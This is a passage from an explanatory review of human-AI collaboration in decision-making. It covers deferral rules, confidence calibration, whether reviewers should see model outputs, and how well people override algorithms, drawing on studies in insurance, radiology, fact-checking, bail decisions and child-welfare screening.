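The calculation so far treats every error as equally bad. If errors have different costs, the system should compare expected costs instead of error rates, which can change where even the easy claims go. Suppose the model's errors on easy claims all consist of paying fraudulent claims, at €1,000 each, while people's errors all consist of querying valid ones, at €50 each. The model's 1% error rate then costs an average of €10 per claim, and people's 4% error rate costs €2. Sending an easy claim to a person would therefore reduce the expected cost of errors by €8, even though people make four times as many. The insurer should do this if a review costs less than €8.

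Some organisations also regard a machine's error as worse than the same error by a person, because it is harder to notice and correct or because customers prefer a human decision. To account for this, Raghu and colleagues multiply the algorithm's errors by a chosen factor. Even a very large factor doesn't necessarily send every case to people. If the algorithm can identify a large group of images on which it makes no errors, it should keep them, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

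When reviewers' time is limited, the best approach is to rank cases by how much handing each one to a person would reduce the expected loss, then work down the list until the time runs out. Pugnana and colleagues prove that this is optimal for a fixed model when people can handle only a given share of cases. A team of reviewers makes the problem harder, because if one analyst is better than the model and all the other analysts, assigning cases by expected loss alone sends every case to that analyst.

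In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) set a separate workload limit for each analyst and use a program to search for the lowest expected cost of assigning the whole set of cases. In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The limits can change from day to day without retraining, to allow for analysts' holidays and different shifts.

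Mozannar and Sontag recommend training the model and the routing rule together, so that a model with limited capacity can specialise in the cases that people handle badly, at the expense of those it will hand over anyway. Alves and colleagues object that the model will then perform worst on the cases it was meant to hand over, which it will have to decide whenever too few analysts are at work. An organisation whose staffing varies therefore has good reason to accept a slightly less specialised model.

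### AI ratings when confidence is high, human ratings when it is low

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a simple form of routing that they call confidence-based hybridization. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, wanted to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They built an AI rater that searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict, and they ran it 50 times on each sentence. They used the most common verdict among the properly formatted answers, and measured the rater's confidence as the share of those answers that agreed with it.

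The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. The researchers then used the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 0.62 and the people's majority vote elsewhere, which raised accuracy to 89.3%. People decided only 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%, and this 10.8-point improvement added 1.6 points to overall accuracy.

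The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because accuracy on these same sentences was near its highest there, so the gain may be a little smaller on new ones. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. Jain and colleagues attribute the result to the AI's fairly good calibration and to people's accuracy falling less than the AI's on the low-confidence sentences. The method never estimates how accurate people are on a particular sentence. It works as long as people are much more accurate than the AI when the AI's confidence is low, as with the hard claims in the example. In a separate fact-checking experiment, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also ended up automating the cases where the AI was confident.

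When the raters saw the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their individual accuracy without help on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference. An organisation using this method would have to repeat these measurements from time to time, even if its model stayed the same.

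### When confidence is a poor guide

A model's confidence scores can be too high or too low overall, or they can rank cases in the wrong order. Scores that are too high or too low can misroute cases under Chow's rule, because it compares each score with a fixed threshold. An insurer with time for exactly 1,000 reviews only needs the ranking to be right, since it will review the 1,000 claims with the lowest scores whether those scores are around 60% or around 95%.

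The confidence a model states in words or numbers is often wrong. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which studies models that read brain scans, concludes that stated confidence does not work for deciding which cases a person should review. It cites audits of medical models in which the average confidence on wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97. If a system sent a person only the answers with confidence below 0.8, a wrong answer with average confidence would go through without review.

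If a model's confidence scores are too high or too low overall, the problem is sometimes easy to correct. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared methods for detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs. The methods that deferred based on the model's uncertainty were all overconfident, and at most thresholds they deferred very few images. But with three of them, accuracy on the remaining images rose as they deferred more, so their scores still ranked the images usefully. A clinic could use past images with known diagnoses to choose its threshold, instead of assuming the scores are accurate.

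A confidence threshold helps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *System Switch* (2026) studies small, fast models that can pass their decisions in a game to a slower one. For the two most accurate fast models without special training, confidence did not indicate which answers were wrong, so passing on their least confident decisions was no better than passing on random ones. A specially trained model was no more accurate than its untrained version, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers well. When it passed on half of its decisions, it and the slower model together reached 82% accuracy. An organisation that chooses a model only by its accuracy could therefore end up with one whose confidence is a poor guide to which cases to pass on. These handovers were between two models, though the same would apply to a handover to a person.

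According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026), raising the confidence threshold never reduces accuracy on the remaining cases if, and only if, the model is right no more often in any band of confidence than on the cases above that band. An insurer might find that its model is right on 92% of claims scored between 80% and 90%, but on only 88% of claims with higher scores. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% would then leave the model with only the claims it gets wrong more often. The insurer can check for this on past claims before it uses the rule.

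Doku finds that the right measure of confidence depends on why the model is uncertain. Counting the similar cases it has seen works well when the problem is that there are few of them. But the count can mislead when the world has changed, as when a model has seen 5,000 invoices from a clinic that introduced a new price list last month. On film ratings split by date, raising a threshold based on such counts reduced accuracy at three points, the same number as choosing cases at random. With measures that took account of how recent the data were, or of disagreement between several models, accuracy fell at only one or two points.

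Even a good ordering of cases helps little if the second decision-maker rarely gets right what the first gets wrong. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that one version of a small model was right 94.1% of the time alone and 92.9% when a tenth of its cases went to a larger general model, which was less accurate at this task. In the main version of the test, which had 1,218 questions, the larger model was right on only 37 that the small model got wrong, so perfect routing could have raised accuracy by about three percentage points at most.

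A result can also look better than it is because of what researchers count as correct. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), a system recommended drug treatments and, in one patient group, passed the half of cases it was less confident about to clinicians. On the other half, its first choice matched the physicians' choice 95% of the time. That figure measures agreement with physicians, not whether patients got better, so any mistake the system and the physicians share counts as a success.

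### Finding out how good the people are

To compare the model with a person, an organisation needs an estimate of the person's accuracy on each kind of case. Many methods for teams assume that every expert has judged every training case, which Alves and colleagues consider unrealistic. In most workplaces, only one person judges each case.

The smaller the gap between the model and people, the more decisions the organisation must check to confirm it. In the 10,000-claim example, the gap on hard claims is 20 percentage points. For that gap to be twice its standard error, the insurer needs to check about 36 decisions by the model and 36 by people. The gap on middling claims is only two points, and the same standard would require about 1,600 of each. However, leaving the middling claims with the model would lead to only 40 more errors than giving them to people.

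*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes a way to train a deferral system with few human labels. The system learns how an expert tends to err from a small set of decisions, then predicts whether that expert would be right on the other training cases. The researchers simulated ten experts who were right about 80% of the time on a standard set of small photographs, and they deliberately used a weak model so that the experts would have something to contribute. With 100 labels per expert, the two best versions reached about 89% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the model alone. This was close to their accuracy with complete labels.

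The method did badly with weak experts. When the simulated experts could recognise only two of the ten kinds of object, it was 0.9 to 12.3 percentage points less accurate than the model alone, depending on the version. A perfect routing rule could never do worse than the model, because it could send every case to the model, so the loss comes from mistakes in learning the rule. An organisation that isn't sure its reviewers are better than the model should compare the whole system with the model alone before relying on deferral.

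### Reviewers who tire or change

Even a good estimate of a person's accuracy may hold for only part of the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in a photo-labelling project who had passed its attention checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points in the second half of the session.

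Small advantages disappear quickly when handlers are tired. If they get 12% of the middling claims wrong instead of 8%, they make 240 errors on the 2,000 claims, while the model would have made 200. The routing can itself cause the fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates a reviewer who improves during a warm-up period and then gets worse as the workload builds up. Only the cases that the system hands over tire the reviewer, so each handover affects how useful later ones will be.

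Mou and colleagues built a system that takes account of the time and of whether the person's recent decisions were right. They tested it by replaying the real answers of three people from the labelling project. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a fixed deferral rule, though with 200 answers per person the smallest gain could be due to chance. In simulations based on the same people, withholding all information about recent decisions lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Most of the benefit came from knowing how accuracy usually changes during a session. A hospital might get much of that benefit from a timetable that sends radiologists fewer difficult scans late in the morning.

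Recent results matter more when someone departs from their usual pattern, but the system gets them only from the cases it hands over. If it has stopped sending cases to a tired radiologist, it has no new results to show whether she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally handing over a case to check. They also warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and that the model takes over more cases whenever it rates the person as less reliable, which reduces human oversight if the model is the one making mistakes.

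Handing a case to a person may also change how well that person performs. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than they did with no model. If this is common, judging deferral by people's accuracy in ordinary work will make it look better than it is.

### Facts the routing rule can't see

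Cases are hardest to route when the person does better because they know something that isn't in the data. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a routing rule achieves the lowest possible error only if it can separate the cases where the person is better from those where the model is. When the person relies on facts missing from the data, the rule can use only the person's average accuracy across all the possibilities for those facts.

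Suppose an insurer receives 200 claims from one vet, 10 of them on stolen forms. The model gets only those 10 wrong, so it is right 95% of the time. The handler, who knows about the theft, gets those 10 right but makes 12 mistakes on the others, so he is right 94% of the time. If nothing in the data distinguishes the stolen forms, the rule leaves all 200 claims with the model and the insurer makes 10 errors. If the rule could take the theft into account, it would send those 10 claims to the handler and the insurer would make no errors. More past claims wouldn't fix this, but the handler could by marking the 10 claims before the model decides them.

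Pugnana and colleagues propose asking the person for a fact the model is missing instead of handing over the decision. In their example, a task has four possible answers, and the correct one depends on two yes-or-no facts. The model has one fact and the person has the other, so each can rule out two answers but has to guess between the other two. No deferral rule can do better than 50%, because whoever decides is still missing a fact. If the person tells the model the second fact, the model can be right every time.

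The method needs a second version of the model, trained on examples that include the extra fact, so someone must first have recorded that fact. In an emergency department, it might be what a patient said about earlier illnesses. Doctors there are already interrupted often, so Pugnana and colleagues limit how often the system may ask for it.

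## Should the person see the model's answer before deciding?

After a routing rule sends a case to a person, the organisation still has to choose whether and when that person sees the model's answer. An insurer could show its claims handler a score of 60% with the invoice. The score may help him find a problem, but he may also read the invoice less carefully, and his decision is no longer independent of the model's. The insurer could instead show him the score only after he has entered a decision. His first judgement is then independent, but he has to do the full work on every claim and may be reluctant to change his decision.

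The insurer could also show reasons with the score, which give the handler something to check but take time to read. It could show the score only on claims where seeing it tends to help. Or it could withhold the score, as in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of breast cancer screening in which radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's findings. Withholding keeps the handler's judgement independent of the model's, but a rule or another person then has to combine the two.

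### Before or after

An answer has more influence if people see it early. *First Impressions* (2026) tested this with AI summaries and user reviews of things people might buy. The summaries changed people's ratings more when they came before the reviews, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. These ratings were opinions, so the experiment doesn't show which order leads to better decisions.

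Seeing advice can also stop people from admitting that they are unsure. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%, though it also made them more willing to override the advice, and they got more answers right. This matters to an insurer because a handler who admits he doesn't know can ring the vet.

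*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared consulting a model before and after answering. In the study, 70 American physicians worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. One group consulted a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other group wrote down their own answers first, then pasted them into the system with the case and got a second opinion. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps.

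The physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85% on average. Those who consulted it second scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw its opinion. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two groups of physicians could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

The second opinions were less independent than the researchers intended. They had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's view. But in a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. Many physicians in the second group were therefore getting their own diagnoses back, which may be why they gained less. A hospital could avoid this by running the model on the case alone and hiding its answer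 until the physician has committed to a diagnosis.

### A curve that shows when to automate

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reduces the choice of what to show to a single curve, V(x), that an organisation can measure. Suppose a calibrated model gives a probability x that a statement is true. V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. Without a person, the system would pick the more likely answer and be right with probability max{x, 1 − x}, the larger of x and 1 − x.

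The system should automate a case if V(x), the accuracy of people who see the model's prediction x, is below the model's own accuracy, max{x, 1 − x}. Otherwise, it should give the case to the person. At x = 90%, the model alone is right 90% of the time. If people who see "90%" are right only 84% of the time, involving them lowers accuracy by six percentage points. At x = 50%, the model is no better than a coin flip, so a person who is right 62% of the time raises accuracy by 12 points. A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the model, because they could always copy its answer.

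The deferral rule in the previous section also compares a person with the model. Here, though, V(x) describes a person who has seen the model's answer, so it already reflects any laziness, distrust or overconfidence that seeing the answer causes.

The shape of the curve determines how much to reveal. Suppose half of the uncertain claims have a score of 40% and half have 60%. If the insurer tells its handlers only that these claims average 50%, their accuracy is V(0.5). If it shows them the exact scores, their accuracy is the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6). When V is convex (curved upwards like a bowl), that average is at least as high as V(0.5), so showing exact scores does no harm. But if V bulges in the middle, for example because people stop trying once the score moves away from 50%, vaguer information leads to better decisions.

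All this assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see. People would have to be as accurate on claims that all score 70% as on a mixture of claims scoring 50% and 90% that the insurer labels "70%". If this assumption holds, data from people who saw exact scores are enough to predict the accuracy of any combination of automating, showing and hiding. An organisation that shows its staff a model's scores may already have those data.

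### Two rounds of fact-checking

In July 2024, the economists had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each, drawn from a Wikipedia-based database in which 65% of the statements were true. They recruited participants online to resemble the US adult population. Each screen showed a statement, OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, a link to a Google search and a slider for the participant's own estimate. Participants earned 35 cents per correct answer and could improve their chances of winning $20 by giving accurate probabilities. GPT-4o had no internet access, so participants could look up facts that it couldn't.

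People who saw the model's probability for each statement were right on 73.5% of the statements, and the model alone was right on 73.3%. Where the model gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time, but where it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they did worse than if they had copied it. People's accuracy plotted against the model's probability was a roughly convex curve, so the best policy was to automate the cases below 33% or above 69% and show people the exact probability on the rest.

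For *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) registered five policies and their cut-offs before the second round. That September, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each policy.

| Policy | Accuracy predicted from round one | Accuracy in round two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automate confident cases, show people the figure on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
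| Automate confident cases, hide the figure on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact figure | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the model's figure | 67.3% | 68.9% |

When people decided every case, showing them the model's figure raised accuracy by 3.5 points. When the system automated the cases where the model's confidence was high, showing the figure on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Hiding the figure then cut the average time people spent per statement from 20 seconds to 16, counting automated statements as zero. This is mainly because the best cut-offs automate slightly more cases when the figure is hidden.

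The economists also calculated how well a formula could do by combining people's estimates with the model's. It reached 75.3%, barely more than the best policy in the table. For this task, simply dividing up the cases achieved nearly as much as closer collaboration could have.

The predictions were least accurate for people working without the model, who did 1.6 points better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think the statements the model was confident about were also slightly easier for people, which violates the assumption that only the displayed probability matters. The error made the model's help look more valuable than it was, but it didn't change which policy was best.

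### Too much faith in themselves

People who do worse than a confident model may trust it too little or trust themselves too much. To find out which, the economists estimated how strongly participants responded to their own evidence and to the model's figure, then compared this with how an ideal reasoner would respond. Ideal reasoning would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting only people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their neglect of the model by 0.1. In the first round, 29% of the statements that participants marked as certainly false were true.

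This analysis wasn't part of the registered plan, and it assumes that everyone combines the two sources in the same way. But the overconfidence also appears in the raw answers, so that finding doesn't depend on the model of how people reason.

People also tried less when the model was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. Across all statements, seeing the model's probability reduced the average time from 48 seconds to 45. The estimated loss in the quality of people's own information was small and mostly limited to statements the model rated as probably false. Reduced effort can do more damage in other settings. The economists cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40%, and people made better decisions with a less precise one.

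The August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would happen with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best policy would send people 13.9% of the cases instead of 45.5%, and they would contribute 0.4 points instead of 2.3. If people saw Sol's figure but still decided every case, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than if they weren't involved.

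These predictions use the 2024 curve, so they assume that people react to a 90% from Sol as they did to a 90% from GPT-4o. The economists also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the database's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Even so, the estimates support part of the capability view, because dividing the cases adds much less when the model is better. They also imply that requiring a person to decide every case would lose more accuracy with Sol than it did with GPT-4o.

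### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays of past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

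The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, and they took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists did use the AI's predictions, since their estimates moved 18% closer to them. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

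The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight, they gave it about 0.26 and their own information 0.88. But underweighting alone can't explain why some predictions did harm, since someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. The researchers attribute the harm to the radiologists treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had just examined.

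Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and a certain shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in those who have it. The odds before the X-ray are 1 to 4. A radiologist who sees the shadow should multiply them by four, giving 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI has detected the same shadow and also gives 50%, so she has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. If she treats the prediction as fresh evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%. Giving the AI a weight of 0.26 would reduce this to 59%, which is still too high.

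The best policy for these radiologists left most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who didn't see its prediction. For one common finding, it involved a radiologist in only 51% of cases, even when the researchers assumed that a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful. If the radiologists had combined the information correctly, the best policy would have given many more cases to a radiologist with AI assistance. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, drew a similar conclusion in an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol. They called for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, RSNA (2025).

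A possible alternative to separating the roles is to train people to combine probabilities, or to train models to concentrate on information that people aren't already using, as Alex Moehring suggests in an interview in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025). Such a model might be less accurate on its own but more useful to a radiologist. Someone choosing between models only by accuracy would then reject it.

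### Showing the answer only where it helps

Giacchetta and colleagues developed a way to estimate the value of the model's answer for each new case, using the measure described in the first section. Because nobody can observe the same decision both with and without the answer, they use past cases that some people judged with it and others without it, and train a system to predict the difference in errors. If the number of answers it may show is limited, the system shows those with the highest predicted value and skips any that would probably do harm.

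In a test on recorded decisions about whether emails were fraudulent, people were right about 79% of the time without the model's answer and 76% when they always saw it. Accuracy rose to about 81% when the system chose which emails to show the answer on, up to 30% of them. Showing it on the most uncertain emails instead never beat hiding it everywhere, because the answer doesn't necessarily help in hard cases. On noisy photographs, people were right 77% of the time without a short list of likely answers and 85% with it. Leaving the list out in a few cases raised accuracy to about 86%.

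The researchers then ran two live studies with 545 people, comparing answers that the system chose to show with answers that participants requested themselves. On the photographs, the system's choices led to 80% accuracy and people's own choices to 77%. On the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, which is not a clear difference. One reason may be that, on the same set of emails, people followed 96% of the advice they had asked for but only 85% of the advice that appeared unasked. Selective automation, with the system enforcing the model's answer wherever it showed one, would have reached 85% accuracy on the emails, again better than advising people.

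### Giving reasons

Explanations might help people decide when to follow a model, but early experiments gave little support for this. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen (2019) and Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations had a small overall effect on people's accuracy in classification tasks. Those studies predate the fluent written explanations that language models now produce. There has also been little research on whether an explanation can show people how much the model's information overlaps with their own. For example, a radiologist who learned that the AI had relied on the same shadow she had already seen would know not to count it as further evidence.

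The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues received the model's reasons and a critique of their own, but no group saw only its diagnoses, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the reasons. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) can isolate the effect of an explanation. Participants choose a pension portfolio, see one recommended by a GPT model, and may then revise their choice. Some see only the recommended percentages, while others see the same percentages with a paragraph explaining them. An insurer could run the same comparison by giving half its handlers only the score, as long as it also recorded whether their final decisions were right.

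### From online fact-checkers to experts

The fact-checkers and the radiologists needed similar workflows for different reasons. On the same scale, where 1 is the correct weight, the fact-checkers gave the model's information a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6. The radiologists don't seem to be overconfident, so teaching them to be less sure of themselves would not address their problem. The economists suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the opposite. That is a guess, because the experiments also differed in the task and the type of AI. The distrust may not be specific to machines. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people changed their minds to a similar degree whether the advice was labelled as coming from a human or an AI.

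Insurance claims may be more like the X-rays than the Wikipedia statements. The fact-checkers' own estimates were only weakly correlated with the model's, partly because they could search the web and it couldn't. A handler and a model that read the same invoice share much more evidence, so the handler is more likely to count that evidence twice. The fact-checkers also saw the correct answer after every statement, which would have helped them learn how far to trust the model. Handlers may wait months to find out that a claim was fraudulent, or never find out.

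An insurer that wants to use V(x) should therefore measure it with its own staff. Suppose handlers who see a score of 90% are right 87% of the time. For that three-point gap to be twice its standard error, the insurer would need about 500 decisions at that score and a reliable way to establish the correct answer for each.

V(x) is also an average over all cases with the same score. The insurer could estimate separate curves for different types of claim or for individual handlers, but only for differences it has recorded. As with the deferral rule, a handler who knows about the stolen invoice forms would still have to mark those claims before the system automates them.

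## Do people override the model at the right times?

A claims handler who has seen the model's answer can mistakenly accept a bad one, for example by paying a claim on a stolen form because its score is high, or mistakenly reject a good one. An insurer can easily count how often its handlers override the model, but it can't tell from that count which mistake they are making.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and three handlers each override it 100 times.

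| | Model's mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Handler with good information | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Handler who is right half the time | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Handler who picks claims at random | 10 | 90 | 180 |

All three handlers override 10% of the model's answers. To tell them apart, the insurer needs to know what share of the model's mistakes each handler corrects and what share of its right answers he rejects. The handler with good information corrects 80% of the mistakes and rejects about 2% of the right answers. For the one who picks at random, both shares are 10%.

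Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without enough checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides it into errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. Skill doesn't always protect people from these errors. In a study described in The Transmitter, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers with the computer's help, though six people are a small group.

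The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm, especially after seeing it make a mistake. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have studied automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in a cockpit, where a person could in principle work out the right answer. They say studies of algorithm aversion mostly involve forecasts of what people will do, where even the best predictor is often wrong.

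### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* and found that formulas did better than experts. He also gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. If an equation gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the equation, because it has no variable for broken legs and the injury settles the matter. The stolen invoice forms are the same kind of evidence in the insurer's case.

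Few facts are that decisive. If the model gives a claim a 95% chance of being valid, the odds are 19 to 1. To justify rejecting the claim, the handler needs evidence that the model hasn't already used and that is more than 19 times as common among invalid claims as among valid ones. A stolen form might be 1,000 times as common, which would cut the probability that the claim is valid to about 2%. A nervous voice on the phone might be twice as common, which would leave the probability at about 90%.

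A handler can do harm by rejecting claims because the caller sounds nervous, as he would for a stolen form. Suppose he overrides the model to reject 10 claims on stolen forms, all of them invalid, and 30 claims from nervous callers that are still 90% likely to be valid. About 3 of those 30 are invalid, so he corrects about 13 of the model's mistakes and makes about 27 new ones. The insurer would have done better with no overrides, and best with only the first 10.

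### Losing faith after a visible mistake

The best-known evidence against trusting people to choose when to override a model comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

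Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true results. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone could then earn a bonus of up to $10 from ten more predictions, but had to use either their own or the model's for all ten.

In all five of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, the model did better than people. Participants who had seen it perform were still less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had watched it outperform them. The same thing happened when the alternative was another participant's predictions, so pride in their own judgement can't be the whole explanation. The researchers argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver will shrug off their own bad choice of detour but may stop trusting a satnav that suggests one.

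An insurer should therefore expect more overrides after the model makes an embarrassing error, whether or not the model has got worse. The experiments are weaker evidence on whether a handler's individual overrides are justified. Participants had the same eight facts as the model, so none of them could know something it didn't, such as a broken leg, and they had to make one choice for all ten predictions instead of deciding case by case.

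### Outcomes that nobody sees

Overrides at work are harder to judge than those in a laboratory, because the outcome is often visible only for some decisions. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. If an American bail judge releases a defendant before trial, the court will find out whether he misses a hearing or is arrested again, but if she detains him, nobody will know what he would have done. An insurer has the same problem with the claims it refuses.

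*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended detention when the new-arrest score was 6. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall. In roughly half of these overrides the judge detained the defendant, so the data don't show what the defendant would have done if released.

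We can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm ranges from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume they would all have behaved well or all behaved badly. Looking only at released defendants is also misleading, because judges have already detained some of the people the algorithm would have released. If those people were riskier than average, the algorithm will look better than it is.

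Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges almost at random within a shift, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants whose risk scores are below some cut-off, and 15% of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90%, and 16% of those released commit misconduct. Extending a straight line through these two points to a 100% release rate gives 17%, which estimates the misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone below the cut-off.

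The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If the group below the cut-off makes up 83% of all defendants, they would compare it with a judge who also releases 83%. If 19% of the people she releases commit misconduct, her rate is two percentage points higher than the algorithm's. Matching the release rates matters because a lenient judge may often override the algorithm just to release more people, which isn't a mistake in prediction.

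On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. About 90% did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Both groups overrode it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so override rates would not have shown which judges did better.

The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when deciding on bail, while the weaker ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, even though such a case has almost no bearing on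 the next defendant.

The method assumes that the researchers extended the line correctly and that judges care only about misconduct. The law in this city does limit judges to that aim, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests or only missed hearings. Judges also had little chance to discover an unusual, decisive fact that the model lacked, because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes.

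Following the model more often does not necessarily improve results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

Some evidence from other fields is similar, but not all of it. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation hired worse employees. They also cite one in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

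### When the score itself is wrong

The judges were trying to outpredict an algorithm that worked as intended, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues studied people whose algorithm sometimes malfunctioned. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

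The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong inputs to the tool, often zeros where there should have been a record. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. This partly avoids selective labels, because even reports that nobody investigated have a recalculated score. The study covers 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

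Workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but the share rose from 58% to 71% for reports with a recalculated risk of at least 18. They also noticed many of its mistakes. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. Of the families investigated in this group, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15% of the others.

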